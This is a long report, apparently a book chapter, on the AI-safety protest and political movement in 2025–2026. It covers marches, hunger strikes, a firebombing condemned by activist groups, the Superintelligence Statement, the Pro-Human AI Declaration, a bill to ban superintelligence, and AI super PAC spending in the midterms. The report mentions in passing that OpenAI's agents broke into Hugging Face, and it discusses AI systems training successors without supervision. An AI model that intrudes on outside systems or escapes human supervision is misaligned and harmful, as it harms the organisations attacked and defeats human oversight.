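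The marchers had a range of complaints. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, while a lecturer who had won a case against Apple talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Three picture-book authors and illustrators came because they believed AI companies were copying their work. A musician wanted a licensing scheme that would permit only legitimate uses of AI. Many people brought up data centres and water, which fits Social Change Lab's finding that environmental harm made people more willing to act than extinction did. Marches are also one of the few places where the two sides of the pause-letter dispute have campaigned together. Lurken thought there were "good points on both sides".

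That week Anthropic was in a widely reported dispute with the Pentagon, but the marchers Transformer's reporter asked had not been following it. This is a small sign that the march drew people who don't work in AI policy.

The San Francisco protest of March 2026 looked more like the old field. Michaël Trazzi, a film-maker who had once worked at FHI, organised it under the name Stop the AI Race. According to Transformer, it drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Soares and Elmore spoke. The protesters wanted each company's chief executive to promise to pause if all the others did, a demand that is hard to turn into a chant. It is the same mutual restraint as in Grace's arms-race games.

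On 19 November 2026, more than 100 people gathered at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters as its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train more capable successors, possibly without human involvement. Members of Stop AI then sat down in front of the doors. Police arrested four people, including Reichstadter, and gave them tickets and a court date (Pho 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* quoted Katja Grace, who four years earlier had collected her colleagues' objections to slowing AI down. She now thought it very dangerous to give more power to AI systems when nobody could know what they wanted.

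The protesters and Anthropic agreed that it would be unsafe to let AI systems design their successors without supervision, which the company had acknowledged in its prospectus, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. They disagreed about whether supervision would be enough. David Krueger, who was at the protest, doubted that the protest would influence Anthropic's employees much, and thought some of them had become too accepting of the company's approach.

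Two days later PauseAI UK led a march from near the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) put the crowd at "hundreds", a similar scale to February. Pull the Plug had called its own march for 5 December, starting from the same place.

### Hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter, then 45, began a hunger strike in a folding chair outside Anthropic's headquarters, taking only water, electrolytes and vitamins. He had left Stop AI the month before, after internal disputes. In 2022 he had fasted for two weeks in Miami to draw attention to climate change. On the first day of the Anthropic strike he delivered a letter asking Dario Amodei to stop developing the technology and to do everything he could to end the race (Thubron, 2025, *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices*).

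Trazzi began his own fast outside DeepMind in London a few days later. A short PauseAI protest had frustrated him, and he thought that pressuring a company meant coming back every day and being "actually annoying". He wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say that he would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did too. This was a much smaller request than Reichstadter's, and it would still have let DeepMind keep powerful unreleased models for its own use.

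Trazzi fasted for about a week and Reichstadter for 30 days. Business Insider, The Verge and others covered the hunger strikes, which got more press attention than most marches of the period would have. According to Morgan, neither company responded.

A new hunger strike began outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. Elliot Callender, aged 22, told the company to stop recursive self-improvement and all training of AI, and to spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty (Davis, 2026, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*). He hoped that a fast of more than 40 days would be bad publicity for Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* reported that he also asked Californians to phone Governor Newsom and request a legislative session on the subject. This request is more practical,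 because a governor has to think about voters and Anthropic could not accept Callender's terms and remain the same business.

When Callender reached his tenth day, Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, saw a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and their willingness to take drastic measures. Expecting people who fear the end of the world to take such measures assumes that the measures work. A campaigner who believes that blockades turn the public against a pause has even more reason to avoid them if extinction is at stake.

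### Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon and the rush of volunteers

About 50 people a week signed up to volunteer with PauseAI before the summer of 2026. Weekly sign-ups rose to about 100 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and reached 681 in the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. These figures come from a Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva republished.

Coxon, a British researcher then aged 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and a few months at Anthropic working on the first stage of training, in which models learn from huge amounts of data. He announced his departure on X on 8 September. He accused both companies of racing towards a superintelligence that could improve itself, and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

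Coxon told AFP at the November protest that he would ideally do safety research, but that there was not enough time and AI had become a political problem instead of a technical one (Boursorama, *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés*, 2026). MIRI had reached much the same conclusion in 2024. Coxon had left Anthropic before his shares vested, but he still held shares in OpenAI. At Stanford he had called the OpenAI shares blood money and then admitted that he liked money, which drew a lot of mockery. A few days later he promised the proceeds to AI safety organisations.

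Leaving a job like that is expensive, which probably helped make him believable. PauseAI had been warning about extinction for three years, but people can easily ignore a stranger handing out leaflets. Miller told Foot that after Coxon's announcement "suddenly the message clicks". When Miller handed out leaflets at Brixton station in south London, people came up to talk to him every few minutes. Many were worried about AI's effect on schoolchildren's thinking or the quality of office work. Younger people more often brought up AI "killing everyone".

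The events seem to have mattered more than anything PauseAI did that month. *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI*, which compares AI protests with those against genetically modified crops, had identified such "trigger events" as crucial to Europe's turn towards regulating the crops, but left open whether AI would have any. An event can only recruit people for a group that already exists, however. PauseAI already had a website and chapters, and it organised protests in London, Paris and Berlin the same week.

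Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI's campaign within days, far more than the 681 who offered to work. The larger figure may include everyone who left an email address. Ten weeks after Coxon resigned, the London march still drew only hundreds.

Opponents of data centres had a similar surge in support without mentioning extinction. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old charity that usually defends green-belt land, said its supporter list had grown from 400 to 4,000. Its members study cooling systems and file freedom of information requests. Maxime Fournes, who heads PauseAI Global, observed that data centres, unlike superintelligence, give people a physical object to protest against.

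### A threat and a firebombing

In November 2025, callers told San Francisco police that Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. Kirchner had disappeared after allegedly assaulting Hall during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up non-violence. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. Stop AI later wrote that it had removed Kirchner and Reichstadter from the group in 2025. Kirchner was still missing when Goldman wrote about the case in April 2026.

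Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. His backpack reportedly contained a manifesto listing the names and addresses of other AI executives.

Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over two years. One, from December 2025, said it was "time to actually act", but PauseAI said none of the messages explicitly called for violence. On Stop AI's forum he introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and according to Stop AI he stopped posting there months before the attack. Both groups said he had never been a member and condemned what he was accused of. PauseAI called violence against anyone "antithetical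 to everything we stand for".

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and longstanding critic of the groups, argued that anxious young people can become radical when prominent figures keep telling them extinction is near, even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, thought it wrong to blame attacks on the mere existence of groups that want regulation or a pause. He thought ignoring people's concerns was more dangerous. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that organised protest gives people "something other than violence to do".

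Moreno-Gama had read warnings about extinction, and he had also met a group that refused to discuss violence with him. The public record does not show what he would have done without either. Fear of extinction is not the only grievance behind such attacks. Within 48 hours, police arrested two other people for shooting at Altman's house, with no reported connection to Moreno-Gama, and that same month a gunman fired into the home of an Indianapolis politician over plans for data centres.

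Transformer found Instagram users, many posting under their full names, who joked about the attack or offered to pay the suspect's bail. Catastrophic-risk organisations, by contrast, quickly condemned it. One of them, the Center for AI Safety, had already dropped its director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, when recordings emerged in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down.

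### The radical flank

The radical flank is the most confrontational part of a movement. It can draw attention to the issue and make the moderates' demands look more reasonable, but it can also discredit the moderates. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, who co-wrote its 2025 report on AI protest, told Transformer that violence is especially likely to leave a whole movement "tarnished".

Her main example of a helpful flank was Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the blockades, and the group said it had failed. But Social Change Lab credits it with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, after which more moderate groups won policy changes.

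The history is encouraging for Stop AI, but it is one case, and most of the evidence that the blockades worked is the order of events. British energy bills were rising steeply in the same period, which gave politicians a separate reason to care about insulation. The blockades also drew attention to an idea that was already familiar and popular, whereas many people use AI and might object to a halt. Social Change Lab's randomised trial did not test the effect of a protest, because its participants only read about AI's harms. A survey of the same people before and after a blockade, alongside others who had not heard of it, would give a better idea of the effect.

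The comparison with genetically modified crops offers some further support, since small protests received outsized media coverage in both cases. But it also suggested that campaigns aimed directly at AI companies would have little chance of stopping them, and Anthropic and DeepMind stayed silent during the hunger strikes, which fits that prediction. The main obstacle in that analysis was a lack of political allies, which is less of a problem now that Sanders, Casar and a group of British MPs have put their names to bills.

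Fournes opposes having a radical flank. He called direct action "extremely counterproductive" and expected it to let AI companies dismiss the whole movement as criminals. PauseAI can expel people who break the law, but it cannot make the public distinguish it from groups that take direct action. Goldman's article appeared because two groups with similar names both had to answer questions about one suspect. Even sympathisers fail to make the distinction. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) urges readers to find groups that organise non-violent direct action, then lists PauseAI alongside Pull the Plug.

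Protesters who break the law also risk jail. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters. The Guardian believed she was the first anti-AI protester jailed for direct action, although police had booked Reichstadter into the county jail in December 2025 for allegedly breaching an order to stay away from OpenAI.

### Anton Leicht's case against a mass movement

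Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, objects to the movement even when it obeys the law. He argued in September 2025 that crude slogans would probably come to dominate it and that it would end up pressing for unworkable or misguided proposals. To grow, a movement has to take in people with many complaints, who may turn out for a moratorium on data centres or a child safety law. He fears that it would drop the issue of extinction in trying to satisfy everyone, and that it would associate serious organisations with people the public regards as crackpots. Leicht thinks that the field's best assets are its credible experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both.

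Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expected an alliance with broader anti-AI groups to bring in passionate people with a poor understanding of the facts, and gave the argument over data centres' water use as an example. Pull the Plug has since provided some evidence for his view. In her speech from the chair, its activist spoke of a 10 per cent risk that AI would wipe everyone out within ten years, and also of fears that 500 data centres would push two-thirds of the country into drought (the Turkish report *Londra'da yapay zeka etkinliği, Pull the Plug eylemiyle kesintiye uğradı*). The group's call for the December march, in *Let People Control AI*, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright, privacy and damage to the environment, but does not mention extinction.

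De Simone responds that a group can welcome people whatever their reasons for joining and still hold them to one demand. PauseAI's November march supports his view so far. On their placards, marchers called AI an extinction threat and told companies not to build artificial general intelligence. The three marchers Yeni Şafak quoted, aged 24, 33 and 60, all talked about human extinction. PauseAI also tries to keep its message acceptable to both American parties, because de Simone thinks partisanship badly damaged the climate movement.

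Rogers thinks technical and policy people underestimate how well the public can follow a complicated subject, and that some of them are rude about it. Leicht is less dismissive of the public than the people Rogers describes. He admitted to Transformer that there was a huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else, and that he had no solution to it.

Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, gave the most practical reply. He argued that Congress will deal with AI one way or another and that the organised groups that turn up will shape what it does. If people worried about extinction stay away, the law will leave out their concerns. This does not refute Leicht, because a movement can turn up and ask for the wrong thing. But Leicht's alternative depends on experts getting good rules without a movement, and their record is mixed. They helped bring about President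 Biden's executive order on AI and parts of the EU's AI Act, but Donald Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law.

Leicht's fear would be easiest to judge if a legislature offered campaigners a moratorium on data centres without restricting superintelligence. Pull the Plug's supporters might well accept, but PauseAI's supporters would have to decide whether delaying data-centre construction was close enough to the pause they want.

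## Petitions, coalitions and election campaigns

Many more people will sign a petition against AI than will march against it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter in 2023, asked for signatures again, this time from people who disagreed with one another about almost everything else.

### The Superintelligence Statement

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls on governments to forbid the development of superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the project has "strong public buy-in". The institute wrote in the preamble that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety had explained its own statement in the same way in 2023.

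*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release for the launch, listed first signatories including Hinton, Bengio, five Nobel laureates, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and an adviser to the Pope. Both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed. By July 2026 the number of signatures had reached 71,390, more than twice the pause letter's total. Of these, 5,000 came from a parallel petition by Ekō, a campaign group that claims 23 million members, so either Ekō asked few of its members to sign or few of those it asked did.

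The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. That breadth was politically useful because the White House was hostile. Transformer reported that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had recently dismissed existential risk, but that one signatory, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, was among Donald Trump's earliest supporters.

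Stuart Russell, who also signed, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. His description covers the condition about science but leaves out the one about the public. A company could meet a safety requirement through good engineering, but under the statement people could still refuse a safe superintelligence because they wanted to keep their jobs or did not want to live alongside it.

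The public buy-in condition therefore matters to the elitism critique. Cremer and Kemp wanted risk policies to await the approval of ordinary citizens, and neither of the two big appeals of 2023 gave citizens anything to approve. But the institute did not specify who would measure buy-in, how much support would count as strong, or whether Americans could give it on behalf of everyone else. At the launch it used its own poll of 2,000 American adults as the measure. Hardin wrote that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public buy-in. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether this was acceptable, and said that the institute had.

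The public's veto also applies only to lifting the ban, which the signatories want to begin without waiting for anyone's approval. They can argue that a ban is the safer starting point while people make up their minds, because a ban is reversible and a superintelligence might not be. The argument is good if the danger is anywhere near as large as they think. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure diseases would answer that delay also does irreversible harm, because people will die waiting for those cures.

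### The New Orleans meeting

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans. The guests did not know who else was coming until they walked in, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a Verge article republished by the Institute for Family Studies. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, pro-Trump commentators, and progressives who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president.

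The institute employs people to build these connections, including a faith liaison and a labour organiser. The biographies on the meeting's website, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), show why the institute and its partners might want to work together. Will Jones, one of the hosts, described religious groups as "influential avenues for change" that could help build bipartisan momentum. Joann Bogard, whose 15-year-old son died after a "choking challenge" spread on social media, wanted laws requiring technology companies to design safe AI products. Teri Olle's group, Economic Security California, had already worked with the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm on SB 1047. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, thought the quarrel between "AI ethics" and "AI safety" was hurting both.

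The institute published the joint text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on 4 March. It contains 33 principles under five headings. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gives the number as 34, probably because the version on the meeting's website lists one principle twice. The declaration does not record which partners asked for which principles, but it is fairly easy to match them.

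| Partner | Main concern | What entered the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Unions | Work and income | Broadly shared prosperity; democratic support for major changes to work |
| Religious and family groups | Family, faith and human dignity | Protection of family and community bonds; no legal personhood for AI |
| Parents and child-safety groups | Chatbots that harm children | Tests for suicidal thoughts before release; criminal penalties for some executives |
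| Catastrophic-risk organisations | Loss of control | A ban on superintelligence with both conditions; off-switches; no self-improving systems |
| Data-centre campaigners | Electricity, water and land | Nothing specific |

The partners gave up little, because the list could be extended to include more demands, but some gained more than others. The child-safety groups got precise demands. The unions got the principle that everyone should share in AI's benefits, but the text did not mention layoffs, wages or collective bargaining. The institute got its October demand included almost word for word. Opponents of data centres got no principle of their own, although the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network endorsed the text.

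The institute also wrote the preamble, in which it claims to speak for "a remarkably broad coalition". The published version matches the institute's draft. The website does not show how much the guests changed the principles, so it is impossible to tell whether they bargained over the text or mostly approved it. If they mostly approved it, their role was closer to consultation than to partnership on Arnstein's ladder.

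The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies, ControlAI and PauseAI all endorsed the declaration. Staff from the American Civil Liberties Union and the conservative Heritage Foundation had gone to New Orleans, but neither organisation is on the list of endorsers. The list includes a sports-photography website and repeats several groups, so its most prominent names matter more than its length. One endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, added that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy. Even endorsers who want companies held liable for harm may well disagree about which harms companies should pay for and when.

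The Future of Life Institute has also worked on its partners' causes. In March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. This work does little to prevent extinction, but it gives parents a reason to believe that the institute wanted more from them than the use of their names.

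### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

The institute brought the coalition to Washington on 15 September 2026 for an all-day Pro-Human Assembly, which drew nearly 300 people. Sanders spoke first and Bannon directly after him. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), a report from the American radio network NPR, found little sign that they agreed on how to regulate the technology. Sanders complained that the public had had "virtually no input into the AI revolution" and hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon, who said "We're not doomers", wanted to stop exchanges of chips, technology and knowledge with China and to remove all Chinese nationals from American laboratories.

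These demands are hard to combine because a worldwide halt needs China's cooperation and inspectors to verify it, while Bannon wanted as little contact with China as possible. They overlap somewhat, since Sanders also favours export controls, but the coalition is much better placed to oppose the AI companies than to agree on a foreign policy. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected any moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States, and wanted the companies to police safety themselves.

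Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the next day (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). By then Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders presented the bill partly as a way to make companies keep their promises (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised in some form to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous to handle, but he argued that none had taken meaningful action.

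Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The agency would monitor advanced systems for dangerous abilities and require developers to remove them. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, though a system able to overthrow a government might be difficult to destroy.

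The bill shares vocabulary with the Superintelligence Statement but differs in what it covers. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially every cognitive task. Sanders and Casar's bill would cover any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It does not specify whether "human" means an average adult or the best specialist. If it means an average adult, a prosecutor could argue that products people already use are illegal. The bill also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to what the field fears but harder to test for.

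Sanders and Casar also dropped both conditions for lifting the ban, scientific consensus and public buy-in. A board of AI experts would advise the agency, but Sanders and Casar's summary doesn't provide for a citizens' panel or vote. Voters could still elect a Congress that repealed the law, and this power is more reliable than an undefined condition in a petition. But they would have to act through the ordinary political system, which Sanders had just described as "a so-called democracy".

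### Whether other causes crowd out extinction

Alex McCoy, who leads work with the left at Humans First, told Transformer that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He called these the "symptoms" of a small group of billionaires having enormous power and nobody to restrain them, and said people who fear extinction are looking at the same problem from another side. John Sherman, who runs a group that explains extinction risk to general audiences, said, "I think we have to take side roads to get to the destination."

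Opposition to data centres may not lead to limits on superintelligence, however. Companies could still build dangerous models even if a state taxed data centres heavily or moved them offshore. McCoy's argument works only if campaigners explicitly connect the two issues and politicians accept the connection.

Sanders is the best example of a politician who did. Before the superintelligence bill, he proposed a moratorium on new data centres. Gizmodo reported that it would last until Congress had passed laws to protect electricity prices, the climate and jobs, to share AI's economic gains with the public, and to require government approval of AI systems before release. The last condition would have restrained dangerous models, while the others would have helped people who had never thought about such models. Between the moratorium proposal and the bill to ban superintelligence, Sanders talked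 to Yudkowsky and Soares, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so his opposition to data centres was not the only thing that led him to propose the ban.

William Lawrence, a founder of the climate group Sunrise Movement, also linked local anger over data centres to catastrophic AI risk when he ran as a Democratic candidate for the House in Michigan. He won his party's nomination partly by speaking to fears about data centres. In a video that Common Dreams described, he then called for a pause on both AI models and data-centre construction, and argued that even a 5 per cent chance of a bioweapon or a rogue AI hacker was too much.

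The evidence for Leicht's fear comes from Congress. While the assembly met in September, House leaders were preparing a vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would shield households from higher energy bills caused by data centres. Johnson was offering voters relief from AI's most visible cost while refusing to slow AI down. If campaigners had accepted this as a victory, the coalition's more popular cause would have displaced the less popular one, as Leicht predicted.

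But displacement has to be judged against what would have happened otherwise. The Future of Life Institute did not cause people's anger about their electricity bills, and Johnson would have had a reason to hold the vote even if no catastrophic-risk organisation had met a union. There is no sign that a stricter law on superintelligence was close to passing and was displaced. The greater danger is that in later negotiations a union or a parents' group may get the part of a bill it cares about and stop pressing for the rest, since the declaration does not oblige anyone to hold out for the other partners.

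### When insiders ask for a slowdown

Some people who build AI also supported slowing down. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to using outside evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei's call and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment.

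Staff who spoke out after Jacob Coxon's resignation did not all want the same thing. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, considered the risk from present models low but put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI argued that no single company or country could solve the problem. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, who had left Google DeepMind, worried most about how much power the laboratories were gaining, a view closer to Sanders's than to Amodei's.

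Their employers' competitive position explains much of the resemblance to the protesters' demands. A company that slows down alone may only let a rival take the lead, as in Grace's games, so both Amodei and the people outside his office have reason to want everyone to slow down together. But they want different outcomes. Amodei wants to control how fast companies build more powerful AI. Stop AI wants them never to build it, and Sanders wants a federal agency to decide what they may do in the meantime.

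Politicians interpreted the executives' warnings to suit themselves. Sanders treated them as evidence for his bill. Bannon said "oligarchs" had finally been forced to admit they had lied about the dangers, according to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Architect Turns on Trump to Team Up With Bernie*, which also quoted Trump calling the warnings a "SICK conspiracy". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that some critics see talk of doom as another kind of advertising for the industry, since only a very powerful product could end the world.

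The advertising theory is weak for Coxon, who gave up unvested shares. It is stronger for a chief executive who can call for a slowdown while his company keeps working. He has something to lose if outside evaluators can publish what they find, and he would have more to lose under a law he can't withdraw from. Protesters can use the executives' words without trusting them, because a regulator doesn't need the companies to be sincere. But the executives' agreement with the protesters also creates a problem for them, because Amodei will gain a good deal of control over what "pause" means if politicians come to see his proposals as the reasonable version of one.

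### Two networks of super PACs

American charities may not campaign for or against candidates, so election money has to come through other bodies. The most important are super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate their spending with candidates. In 2026 the AI industry funded both sides.

The network opposed to strict regulation, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had spent heavily in 2024 to reward friendly candidates and punish unfriendly ones in both parties. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) described the network's structure, drawing partly on The Intercept's analysis of Federal Election Commission records. A main super PAC collects the money, which Think Big spends on Democrats and American Mission spends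 on Republicans. A non-profit arm can run "issue ads" without naming its donors. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million between them.

The network announced $140 million in commitments and reported raising $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million raised directly. These figures can all be accurate, because the larger ones cover the whole network, though a large announced total is also useful to a group that wants legislators to fear it.

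Public First, led by the former representatives Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Its political group, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to a review of commission records in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). By late June, "pro-safety" groups, which want more regulation, had spent nearly $28 million on the elections, compared with $22 million by groups like Leading the Future, according to Fortune (2026).

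Groups that wanted more AI regulation sometimes opposed the candidates who wanted the most. In the Illinois primaries in March, Leading the Future's Democratic arm and Jobs and Democracy PAC, which Anthropic funds, both opposed progressives who called for fairly heavy regulation and higher taxes on the wealthy, Fortune (2026) reported. In North Carolina, a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee survive a progressive challenger, though there may have been good reasons to prefer Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI.

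A third group, Guardrails Alliance, began in June to oppose industry-backed candidates. Casar wanted Democrats to refuse AI money altogether. Common Dreams (2026) reported a poll for Guardrails Alliance's sister organisation, in which about three-quarters of voters in three states said they were less likely to support a candidate funded by super PACs that AI companies or their executives back. Public First fits that description, as does Leading the Future.

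### The race in Manhattan

The two big networks opposed each other most directly when Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, almost a quarter of its reported total for the year. Bores lost the primary in June.

Leading the Future could use Bores's defeat to warn other politicians against regulating AI, but it gained less than it might have hoped. The winner, Micah Lasher, supports a moratorium on data centres, which Bores did not, according to an article that Encode republished. The campaign also angered many OpenAI employees, and Brockman later backed out of a planned $25 million donation. Another large donor, Ron Conway, distanced himself from the network in October.

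In most other contests the networks chose likely winners. According to an article on the website of Representative Ted Lieu's office, 25 of the first 28 candidates Leading the Future backed won their primaries, while Public First had lost only the Bores race out of 11. A group that backs mostly safe candidates will have a good record whether or not its money changes any votes. Supporting a future legislator can still help a group get a meeting, and perhaps make the legislator more cautious.

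Leading the Future still had $31 million in July (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)), and Carson planned to spend in 50 to 60 races. But The Intercept found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, and that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. It attributed the industry's retreat to public feeling about data centres and AI itself.

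### The midterms of November 2026

Democrats won decisively in November, including in places that had long voted Republican. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report published before two of Leading the Future's races had been settled, gave these totals:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
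| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41 | 10 |
| Share who won | 85% | 59% |

The last row is a poor guide to influence, because Leading the Future spread its money among many safe seats. Its riskier choices did badly. Committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier, and she lost. Two Republican House candidates who had each received more than $500,000 also lost (UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). Several Republicans backed by Public First lost too, so party probably explains these results better than AI money does.

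Public First could cite two winners who had already written AI legislation: Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. They are more useful to the field than two ordinary legislators because they know how to draft a bill and have seen how companies attack one. Public First had transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, but it is unknown whether he would have won without it.

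Data centres were the clearest AI issue in the campaign. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, credited unease about them with helping Democrats win the governorship of Texas and a Senate seat in Ohio, and voters in 43 cities chose to restrict data centre construction. An exit poll reported by the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* found that 56 per cent of voters considered "AI and data centers" crucial or a major factor in their decision. Because the question combined the two, the result doesn't show how many were worried about extinction and how many about electricity bills.

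Some candidates did mention extinction in ordinary campaign speeches. Jon Ossoff, re-elected as a senator for Georgia, told supporters that technology titans were building bunkers while warning that their AI "risks human extinction". He used the danger to make a point about the rich, much as McCoy had recommended. Such a speech introduces the subject to people who would never read a book by Yudkowsky, but it doesn't commit Ossoff to any particular law.

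Some of the winning candidates that Leading the Future backed may also disappoint it. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI regulations that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails on AI. Voters' unease about AI seems to have limited the influence of the group's spending.

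The network still has an easier task than its opponents, because it can succeed by blocking legislation. Its spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The next dispute is over whether Congress should pass a single national system that overrides state laws. Leading the Future wants one with few restrictions. The main American laws on advanced AI to come out of the campaigns since 2023, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, are both state laws. If a weak federal law replaced them, catastrophic-risk organisations would lose some of what they have gained.

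## Who pays, who decides and whether the priorities changed

Super PACs have to report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, so anyone can look up what Greg Brockman gave to Leading the Future. American charities publish a yearly tax return, Form 990, that lists their income, directors and grants, but they may remove donors' names from the public copy. Groups organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which can lobby without a charity's limits, may do the same. Outsiders therefore rely largely on what each organisation chooses to publish about who funded its turn to the public.

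### Donors and directors

The Future of Life Institute is one of the organisations that are more open about their funding. According to its *Finances*, it spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities. Media and outreach cost $5.8 million, about 30 per cent of the rest. The institute has received more than 1,800 donations since 2014, but its largest donor "by far" is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. It accepts no money from governments or from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), although Elon Musk funded its first research grants. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute*, an entry in its grants database, includes four general-support grants between 2017 and 2020, totalling $626,000.

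Buterin made his main gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, without conditions, and has no part in its decisions. Part of the gift serves as an endowment, so the institute could get through 2025 with little fundraising. This protects it from donors who might want to steer it, but also from public disapproval. If supporters disliked a new campaign, the institute would lose little income, unlike a charity that depends on thousands of small subscriptions.

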